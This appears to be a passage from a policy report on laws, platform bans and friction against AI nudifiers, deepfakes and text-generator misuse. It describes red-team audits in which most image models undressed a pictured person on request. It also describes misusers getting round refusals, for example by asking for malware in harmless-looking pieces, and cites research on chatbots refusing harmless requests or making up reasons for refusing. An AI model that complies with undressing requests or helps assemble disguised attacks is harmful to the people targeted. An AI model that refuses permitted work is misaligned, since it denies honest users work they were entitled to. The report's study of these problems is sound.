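Two of the forums are pornography sites, which the researchers call Website A and Website B. Website A has a section for AI fakes and deepfakes of adults with some public profile. Website B's users label their own posts, and the relevant labels are "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The researchers also read the text of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board where people request sexual material. They found that 86% asked for NCII, usually of a private person such as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

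For each count, the researchers built a synthetic control from other pornographic sections of the same forum. They then repeated the calculation for each of those sections, as if the law had targeted it, and ranked all the sections by how far each moved away from its control after the event compared with before. If the deepfake section ranked first out of 27, the p-value was 1 in 27, or 0.037, the lowest the test could give.

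| Forum and section | What they counted each week | Average gap from the control | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
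| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Some of these rises are large. The gap on Website A is about half the section's average weekly posts over the whole study, and the gap on 4chan is about a third of the board's average. On Website B, the gap is a little over a tenth of the AI-generated posts. The only estimate below zero, for celebrities on Website B, could easily be due to chance.

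### How much of the rise was displacement

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. They compare this with 2018, when Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking, FOSTA and SESTA, and two large sex advertising sites stopped operating. Within months, advertisements and visits increased on offshore sites beyond the reach of American courts.

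Displacement can't explain most of the increase in deepfake activity, though. MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts over its seven years, or about 130 a week. Weekly posts in Website A's deepfake section alone rose by more than five times that number. Even if MrDeepfakes had been several times busier than usual in its last months, its users could not have written most of the extra posts on the three forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge net growth as well as movement between sites.

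The timing on Website A also suggests another cause. Activity there began to pull away from the control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved the event back to 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act, the deepfake section diverged from its control much more clearly. They suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. A simpler possibility is that AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would have increased posting in the deepfake section but not in the ordinary pornography sections used as its control.

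The results for Website B are hard to interpret because its "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of invented people. The label was fairly new, and users may have started using it for pictures they would once have labelled "Fakes" or "Celebrities". An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so the event happened while the site was recovering. The researchers mark the 4chan result as significant because its p-value of 0.100 is the lowest the test allowed with ten sections, but that is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

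The study's main limitation is that the researchers saw no sign that any of the forums was removing material. Platforms did not yet have to, so the study tests a law that Congress had announced but nobody was visibly enforcing on these sites. In the cost model, the Act raised the penalty, F, but left the chance of a penalty, p, close to zero for an anonymous poster. The evidence on crime suggests that raising F alone should deter few people, and it produced no visible fall on these forums.

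### Removal duties from May 2026

Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Take It Down Act have had to let victims request the removal of images. They must remove the images, and any identical copies they know about, within 48 hours, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). On 20 May, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these duties, sent warning letters to 12 nudifier companies. FTC staff wrote that they had reason to believe each recipient was a covered platform and had failed to comply. Companies that ignore the law risk civil penalties of up to $53,088 per offence, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

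A duty to remove reported pictures works poorly against nudifiers. The customer downloads the picture, and the victim may never learn that it exists or which site made it, so she may be unable to report it. The duty is more useful against sites that display pictures publicly, but it still depends on the operator to act.

The three forums in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study would probably respond very differently to the law. Website A seems to ignore both copyright complaints and removal requests, and its registration records point to Belize. Website B keeps a list of more than 700 people and companies who have asked it not to host their material, and appears to honour their requests. 4chan tells victims how to file a request, but its posts disappear within days, so by the time anyone acts, the picture may be gone and other people may have saved it. The law is therefore likely to work best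 on Website B, which already cooperates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end more than seven months before the removal duties began. American authorities have also gone beyond letters and seized sites that host deepfakes, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (July 2026). Seizing a site does not depend on its operator obeying removal rules, but users can still move elsewhere, as they did after Reddit closed its deepfakes board.

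### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 and announced in May that it would remove models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment companies that did not want to be associated with nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), so financial friction for the site led to a prohibition for its users. Civitai paused card payments on 23 May, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite it as a site that turned to cryptocurrency.

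Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site. *Deepfakes on Demand* had earlier used its own criteria to count models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% of those models depicted women. The women ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Civitai's users had time to save models before the site deleted them. They began organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when the site indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. Civitai then gave uploaders a short period before removing their models. Someone wrote a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 there, about a tenth of the number deleted. The rest may be gone, or people may be storing them where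 no reporter has looked.

The copies on Hugging Face are harder to find than the originals were, because they have names such as "Test model" and don't come up in searches for the celebrity. To find one, a user has to know about a separate website, built by the archivists, that matches each deleted model with its copy. Members of the Discord group can do this in about a minute, but someone who used to browse Civitai out of curiosity has probably never heard of the site.

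Civitai's ban is therefore porous, but fairly strong for casual users. How much it reduced use is unknown, because that would require download counts for the copies, and some of the 5,000 may be the models people wanted most. Deleting the models without notice would have left less time to save them, but it would have been unfair to people who had uploaded harmless ones. The archive includes two models of Vladimir Putin, for example, which someone could use for satire.

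### Undressing without a special model

Newer image editors have made Civitai's ban less important. A few years ago, making a convincing fake of a particular woman usually required a model trained on many photographs of her. Many editors now need only one photograph and a one-sentence instruction. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these editors as "Spaces", free demos that people can use in a browser without installing anything.

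AI Forensics audited these Spaces in June 2026, and *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests. The researchers first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of those Spaces had an output check added by their author, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

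A model can refuse a request even if the Space's author has added no safeguards, so the researchers also tested the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in six plain words for a topless version. Seven of the nine models complied.

For the third test, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise the Spaces for adult use. In a week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A second AI model classed 73% of these as sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones, or about 60% of all requests, were to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the targets, and 6.7% of the sexual requests concerned a child. Only 3.6% involved a recognisable public figure.

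Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, since a Space that advertised itself as a nudifier would attract more such requests. But the figure could be too high for ordinary Spaces, because people who received an error may have reworded their request, and each new wording would count separately. Some of the uploaded pictures may also have shown people who do not exist. Even so, in seven days an unknown tool received hundreds of attempts to undress someone, perhaps from hundreds of people, and each attempt took only a photograph and a request.

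Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, but these Spaces had hardly any friction to enforce the rule. In July 2026, the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress (2026) wrote to Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, citing the audit's conclusion that the platform had "virtually no safeguards" against NCII.

Defenders of open-source software reply that Hugging Face is a library, and that if it is responsible for what its users do, then so is GitHub or any cloud provider. The Next Web describes this view, which holds that safeguards belong in the model and in the law. The argument is reasonable for model files that people download and run elsewhere. It is weaker for Spaces, because Hugging Face runs them on its own computers. It therefore has much the same control as the provider of any hosted model, and could check every uploaded photograph before a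 Space processes it.

### What the European Union banned

After the Grok scandal, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a new ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has applied to AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

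The rule treats a system differently depending on what its provider intended. If the purpose of a system is to make NCII, nobody may put it on the EU market. If it can make NCII but has another purpose, the ban applies only when both of these conditions hold:

- Making NCII is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that does not require significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

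A prohibition on the provider of a general image generator therefore reaches users as friction. The regulation's introduction suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Most of these make misuse harder, which raises c, and detecting abuse can raise p. In the worked example, a simple ban would remove tool A for everybody, but the European rule lets the provider keep A available if it makes A hard enough to misuse.

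This arrangement penalises the party that regulators can find. An anonymous user will almost never be fined, but a company such as xAI has an address, European customers and money. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider that compares this fine with the cost of a filter will usually install the filter.

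It is less clear how good the filter has to be. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent NCII or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that is adequate one year may therefore fall short the next if competitors improve theirs. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, argued before the text was final that no safeguard prevents every misuse and that independent experts should be able to verify providers' claims. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

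### The limits of the wording

Seck and Maier also warned that many of Grok's pictures, such as those of women in bikinis, might fall outside the ban. The final text does leave out realistic pictures in which the intimate parts are not visible, along with cartoons and physically impossible bodies. Most of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on Grok involved making clothes more revealing, and the new rule would not cover some of them. The narrow definition keeps virtual fitting rooms and medical imaging outside the ban, but it also excludes altered photographs that humiliate women without showing them nude.

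For open-weight models, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting the few lines of code that run a safety filter hardly seems significant, and fine-tuning a model for $50 might or might not count. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result, which is treated as a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had supported a ban because it would hold providers and users of AI systems accountable where national criminal laws differ. But Köver notes that the group also opposed making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, arguing that this would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies.

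The Next Web argues that the ban wrongly targets apps when the capability is available on Hugging Face, but the ban's wording seems to cover more than apps. A Hugging Face Space that undresses a person in response to six plain words, without any modification, looks like a foreseeable and reproducible source of non-consensual intimate imagery. Regulators would still have to decide whether the provider is the hobbyist who built the Space, the company that trained the model or Hugging Face itself.

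The rule on users prohibits a "deployer" from using any AI system to make NCII, but the AI Act as passed in 2024 defined that term to exclude personal, non-professional use. A man who makes such an image of his neighbour at home may therefore not be covered. An EU directive on violence against women will require every member state to criminalise making such images from 2027, but only when the person who made them also makes them accessible to the public.

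### Britain, Minnesota and the app stores

Britain's ban relies on criminal law instead of fines on companies. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, suppliers of nudifiers can go to prison, and a separate offence covers the person who makes the fake picture. The Home Office published its police guidance on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October, more than three months after the supply offence took effect.

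| | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | UK offence for suppliers | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Publishing NCII, and platforms that fail to remove it | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a generator | Providing a system that makes NCII, or deploying one for that purpose |
| Effect of safeguards | None on the duty to remove | A defence if the supplier took all reasonable steps | Adequate ones make a general-purpose system lawful |
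| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per offence for platforms | Three years in prison | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| In force | May 2025, and May 2026 for removal | June 2026 | December 2026 |

The British and European rules differ most for individuals who run a nudifier on their own. A prison sentence may deter them more than a fine they could never pay, but only if the police can identify them and they live in a country that will cooperate. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, difficulty getting platforms' data and national borders can hinder prosecutions under Britain's deepfake laws.

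Legislators can also draft a ban too broadly. Minnesota prohibited nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), of Techdirt, called the law badly drafted and "pretty clearly unconstitutional", and argued that it let Musk pose as a defender of free speech. The ban therefore risks creating sympathy for nudifiers, which are widely disliked. A law with a narrower definition and an exception for safeguards, like the European one, gives companies less to object to.

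App stores can enforce a ban without tracing the operator. The Commission has used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. That law requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. As Seck and Maier point out, it does not cover nudifiers that operate outside such platforms, so the AI Act is needed for the tools themselves. In the worked example, the two laws together restrict tool A and make tool B harder to find. Apple and Google had already removed many nudifiers by the summer, so the requests may have little effect in their stores and more in search results and advertisements.

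### The first day of the European ban

Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million.

The journalists uploaded a photorealistic picture of an AI-generated person to ten sites. None refused it because of its content. Eight began undressing the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be a tick box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. That probably falls short of the regulation, under which systems intended for such pictures should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

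The test used a picture of a person who did not exist, but the law protects only identifiable people. A site could in theory compare uploads with photographs of people who have refused consent, and the test would not have detected this. None of the sites appears to claim to have such a system.

A first-day audit also can't show what effect enforcement will have. National authorities, such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and they had only just gained the power to act. The Bundesnetzagentur has more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act, according to a newspaper report that Köver cites, but those duties extend far beyond nudifiers. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

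The audit does show that the biggest operators did not leave as the ban approached, although they had known its date since July. Earlier measures do not seem to have shrunk the trade either. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudifiers a year earlier, against 38 million now. The lists may not be comparable, but a fall in traffic would be hard to reconcile with those figures. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* had already concluded in 2025 that making NCII was as easy as ever, even though the closure of MrDeepfakes had limited its distribution.

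Fines alone will probably not work on operators who hide. The maximum fine of €35 million is roughly what the entire trade was thought to earn in a year, but regulators can collect it only from people they can identify. The sites' suppliers are easier to identify. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, that Meta was running ads for the platform behind one of them, and that at least two sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Even if European pressure led Cloudflare and Google to withdraw, the Qwen weights would remain available to new sites.

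Measuring the effect of enforcement would require repeating the visit count over several months and comparing the EU with the rest of the world. If visits from the EU fell while visits from elsewhere held steady, enforcement would be a plausible cause. The comparison would need to include smaller sites and account for people in the EU using VPNs.

Inspectors also need a lawful way to test the sites, since uploading a real woman's photograph without her consent would create the kind of image the law forbids. Mantzarlis proposes either giving regulators full access to how nudifiers process uploads or letting testers use photographs donated for the purpose. For child sexual abuse material, the regulation already allows authorised testing of whether a system complies.

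## Bans and friction applied to text generators

Almost everyone who uses a text generator such as ChatGPT is doing something harmless, unlike the customers of a nudifier. A fraudster who wants a message translated makes the same request as a shopkeeper. A country that blocks a chatbot therefore mostly blocks ordinary people, and research on such blocks describes how those people responded.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

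On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, which began the next day. The authority imposed it because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, not because of misuse. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the activity of about 1,800 people in Italy with that of 6,400 in Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, the chance that an Italian user published a release (a finished version of a piece of software) fell by about half, but only among users who had listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of that group published a release on a typical day. Three other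 measures of their activity did not change significantly, and the fall in releases disappeared after the two days.

The paper that replaced this one, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found a smaller effect. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant change in overall output. The chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a reported fault or request) fell by about a third. Less experienced programmers did more work than before, and were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave beginners faulty code that they could not check, or simply distracted them. Models write much better code now, so a block today would probably harm beginners more.

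*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week of the block. It looked only at that week because circumvention was expected to weaken the effect later. None of these figures shows how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT. A programmer could keep working by getting round the block, switching to GitHub's AI assistant, which still worked, or managing without AI.

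Like China's block of Instagram, the block suddenly took away a popular service, and many people at least tried to get round it. Searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and by 21 points on average over that week. They died down within a few days, perhaps because people had found a VPN that worked or because they had lost interest. Some people also turned to Tor, free software that hides a user's location by passing traffic through other people's computers. The number of Italians using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to detect, rose by about 10%, while the number using the ordinary ones hardly changed.

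### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In ChatGPT's early days, a user needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. The Chinese government also restricts the service.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists in these countries used ChatGPT less. They collected about 340,000 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication). Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a program to tell the polished copies from the originals. The program did better than two well-known commercial detectors, including on papers whose authors had declared using AI.

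By August 2023 the program was flagging about 22% of abstracts from China and 11% from countries where ChatGPT was available. Over the whole study, after allowing for subject and month, the flagged share was higher in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited, by 7.9 percentage points for biomedical preprints and 2.2 points for preprints in fields such as computing, physics and mathematics. The difference was not significant in the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot.

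The program classifies abstracts by their style, so it makes mistakes. It flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. These error rates were similar enough in the two groups of countries that they can't explain the later gap. But they make the results for the first ten weeks hard to interpret, because few scientists can have been using ChatGPT for their abstracts so soon.

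Bao and colleagues accept that ChatGPT use in permitted countries could look lower than it is. A scientist in Shanghai who writes in a second language may use ChatGPT to polish an abstract, while one in Boston may use it just as often for code, which leaves no trace in an abstract. They also can't rule out that some of the later text came from other chatbots, or that the instructions they gave ChatGPT to create the polished copies differed from the ones scientists use.

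The largest difficulty in judging the restrictions' effect is that demand may differ between countries. If Chinese scientists had more to gain from ChatGPT than others, they might have used it even more without the restrictions. Bao and colleagues checked this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about two points higher in those where ChatGPT was prohibited. Those countries differ in other ways, and more than 80% of the preprints from prohibited countries came from China, so the study mostly compares one country with many. The restrictions did not keep use low, but the study can't show how much use they prevented.

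This is probably because people sold workarounds such as ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and internet addresses, and some ran servers that passed requests on to OpenAI. As with nudifiers, a few skilled people did the difficult part for other users.

### What programmers and scientists can show about misusers

Neither study measured misuse, and both covered people who are better than average with computers. A scientist whose career depends on publishing in English, or a programmer with a deadline, has a good reason to spend ten minutes setting up a VPN. In the cost model of misuse, v was high and c was low for these users, so they got around the bans.

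The studies are probably a fair guide to an organised fraud gang or a government propaganda unit, which has at least as much reason to pay and has staff to do it. They are a poor guide to a schoolboy who wants a chatbot to write abusive messages to a classmate, because he may be more like the people in China who found it too much bother to get around the firewall, and neither study counted the people who gave up.

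A national block also misses most text fraud because the writer and the victim can be in different countries. Italy's block applied to people in Italy, so a scammer in Cambodia could still use ChatGPT to write to Italian victims. Propaganda from abroad works the same way.

### What each control costs a misuser

A provider can try to make a chatbot harder to use for a minority of users it can't easily identify, rather than closing the chatbot to a whole country.

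An identity check may require anything from a phone number to a passport. Casual misusers mainly face the risk of exposure, since the service knows who they are. An organised group buys someone else's identity, and the traders who sold phone numbers and accounts to Chinese scientists can sell them to fraudsters too. Exposure also matters less to people whom the police are unlikely to reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users in Cambodia who identified themselves as scam workers, one of whom gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Some scam workers do think about punishment, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that workers at a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, asked what criminal penalties people face for online fraud.

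To get around a regional block, a misuser needs a VPN and sometimes a foreign phone number. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, yet in 2025 it banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled operations that security companies link to the country, although it could not confirm who ran them. Accounts that probably belonged to people in China used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and draft emails to American officials and policy analysts. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Russian users also hid behind VPNs.

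Monitoring forces misusers to disguise their requests. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. This takes time and enough skill to know which pieces to ask for, so refusals would stop a novice more often than a professional. Fraudsters need less disguise because much of their work is translation and polite correspondence. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns in an account's activity over time instead of judging each request alone.

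When monitoring detects misuse, the provider usually bans the account. The misuser loses any saved conversations and has to open another account, which is cheap by Musser's estimate. A ban is a bigger obstacle if the provider also requires proof of identity, because each new account then needs a new identity.

Vetted access is a stricter control for sensitive work such as finding security flaws. The provider refuses certain requests from the public but answers them for people or organisations it has checked. Someone intent on misuse needs convincing credentials or control of an approved user's account, and either is much harder to get than a VPN. Vetted access would not work against propaganda, because no provider will vet everyone who wants help writing a paragraph.

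A provider can also send risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Misusers then get less capable help. This could be enough to stop someone trying to break into a well-defended network, but it would make almost no difference to someone who wants a love letter in Indonesian.

Testers found ways past Grok's image filters within minutes, though that doesn't show how long stronger safeguards on text models would hold.

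### What banned operators did next

OpenAI's threat reports are the best public record of how operators respond to these controls. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules.

Some banned operators came back. OpenAI first described "Stop News", a Russian influence operation apparently run by a marketing company, in October 2024. By 2025 its operators had new ChatGPT accounts and were writing for the same fake news outlets aimed at Africa and Britain. They made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before. Instead, they used it to write scripts for short videos and sometimes prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference, noted a drastic fall in the operation's AI images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings.

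The bans and publicity may have changed what the operation made, but they did not stop it. It had little success. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube and TikTok channels, which used an AI newsreader, did better, with about 1,900 followers each and one video that got 63,300 views.

Large scam centres also tend to restart after a disruption and change some of their habits. Operators in Cambodia asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text because people online had started to treat them as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp closed one operation's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them, which suggests they still had the contacts.

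Other operators used several models at once. A group of Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's open-weight model. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted an influence operation involving the same people as one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A ban by one provider, like the closure of one pirate site, can leave users free to go elsewhere.

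A third response was to go ahead without the model that refused. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports the user submitted described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on the organisation's own computers.

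The campaign seems to have reached almost nobody. OpenAI found YouTube videos with fewer than ten views, and the most popular meme it found had 108. The user said that social platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. This fits the idea that friction limits propaganda better where people post it than where they write it. OpenAI noticed something similar with a Russian network. Some of its AI-written posts reached tens of thousands of people while others from the same batch reached almost none, and their reach seemed to depend on the popularity of the account that posted them.

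Propagandists were still using hosted models in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which had produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists.

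The Russian campaign shows that an operation may depend very little on a chatbot. Its operators set up a fake research centre and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. Closing the operators' accounts took away ChatGPT's help with forged documents, but the operators still had their staff.

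None of these cases shows an operator giving up, and the reports would be unlikely to show it if one did. If a banned propagandist never returns, OpenAI cannot tell whether that person has stopped, moved to DeepSeek or opened an undetected account. It learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back for help with the paperwork. OpenAI calls one set of its findings about users linked to the Chinese government a "limited snapshot".

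Providers know only about the misuse they catch, and they probably catch careless operators more often than careful ones. The reports also describe selected cases and don't count attempts, so they can't show what share of banned operators return. The reports do show that some well-funded operators treat a refusal or a ban as a small setback. They include very few casual misusers, who might have stopped after one refusal.

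### Open-weight text models as substitutes

How much a provider's controls can achieve depends on how much a misuser loses by switching to another model. The usual estimate is that the best open-weight text models trail the best hosted ones by six months to a year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes this range from the research group Epoch AI, and *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (October 2026), a proposal by physicists, gives the same range. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (October 2026) described the gap as narrow and found no sign that it was widening.

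A lag of this size hardly matters for most fraud and propaganda. A scammer needs fluent messages in the victim's language, and models from a year ago could already write them. Musser found that a large propagandist can switch to an open-weight model of nearly equal quality at almost no cost. Price is no obstacle either. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek.

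The lag matters more when misuse requires the strongest model available. The *Blueprint*, written by physicists, says that open models are noticeably less useful for their work and that researchers who had to rely on them would be at a disadvantage. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software probably faces the same disadvantage. If a provider restricts help with finding such flaws to vetted users, defenders get perhaps six to twelve months to repair them before an open model can find them too.

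That head start may be shorter for some dangerous subjects. In an August 2025 test on practical laboratory problems in biology, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model. DeepSeek and another Chinese model did about as well. All the leading models scored close to OpenAI's estimate for an expert, so the test may have been too easy to distinguish them.

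A government ban on open-weight text models would affect many legitimate users. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers about language models and found that 44% of those using a single family of models in 2026 had chosen an open-weight one. Copies that people had already downloaded would also keep working. Removing models from the main hosting sites does less than a ban, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

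The 2026 threat reports show that some misusers still use hosted models instead of open ones. Hosted models are better and easier to use, and a ban is only a minor setback. If providers made bans more disruptive, more of these operators would presumably move to open models. That would still hinder them a little, but the provider could no longer observe their activity or collect the evidence it passes to other companies.

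### The cost to everyone else

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied how filters affect people who mean no harm. They read the rules of 14 text and image generators and analysed 130 Reddit posts about six of these tools, with more than 3,800 comments. The posts suggested that filters generally blocked openly malicious requests, and some users were glad of it. But users of five of the six tools reported that harmless requests were refused.

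Filters that react to single words caused some of the refusals. One user could not ask for a portrait using the word "headshot", presumably because it can also mean a shooting. Fiction was a particular problem, since medieval stories, for example, usually contain fighting. Google's Gemini refused to write a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps on the grounds that it could be dangerous. Refusals were also inconsistent. An image generator rejected a wedding between Batman and Catwoman but accepted one between two other comic-book heroes.

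People who wanted to know what they had done wrong often got a vague message or an explanation the chatbot had made up. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal without going to court, and these appeals mostly covered account restrictions. One user waited five months to get an account back. Another received so many warnings "for nothing" that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool.

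Reddit posts over-represent people with a complaint. Gao and colleagues also collected the posts in October 2024, so newer filters may work better. The study can't show what share of harmless requests the tools refused, but even a fairly accurate filter would refuse many of them because misuse is rare. The filter in the example of Anderljung and Hazell's formula was well worth having, yet it would refuse about 25 harmless requests for every misuse it stopped.

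Sending those requests to a weaker model would harm honest users less than refusing them. If the weaker model still gave honest users three-quarters of the benefit, they would lose only a quarter as much. The filter's score on the formula would rise from about 4 to 16, provided the weaker model did not help misusers at all. That assumption is plausible for difficult hacking but not for fraud letters, where the weaker model would still be useful to fraudsters as well as honest users.

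Filters can also block uses that protect people from fraud. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. A crude filter that refused to discuss suspicious messages would hurt potential victims more than scammers, who could rewrite their requests.

Some frustrated users may move to tools that refuse nothing. Gao and colleagues did not follow the people who quit, but one of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had made that move. Few such users would go on to commit fraud, but they would add to the demand for unrestricted tools. Some would also help improve those tools or teach others to run them, making them easier for fraudsters to use too.
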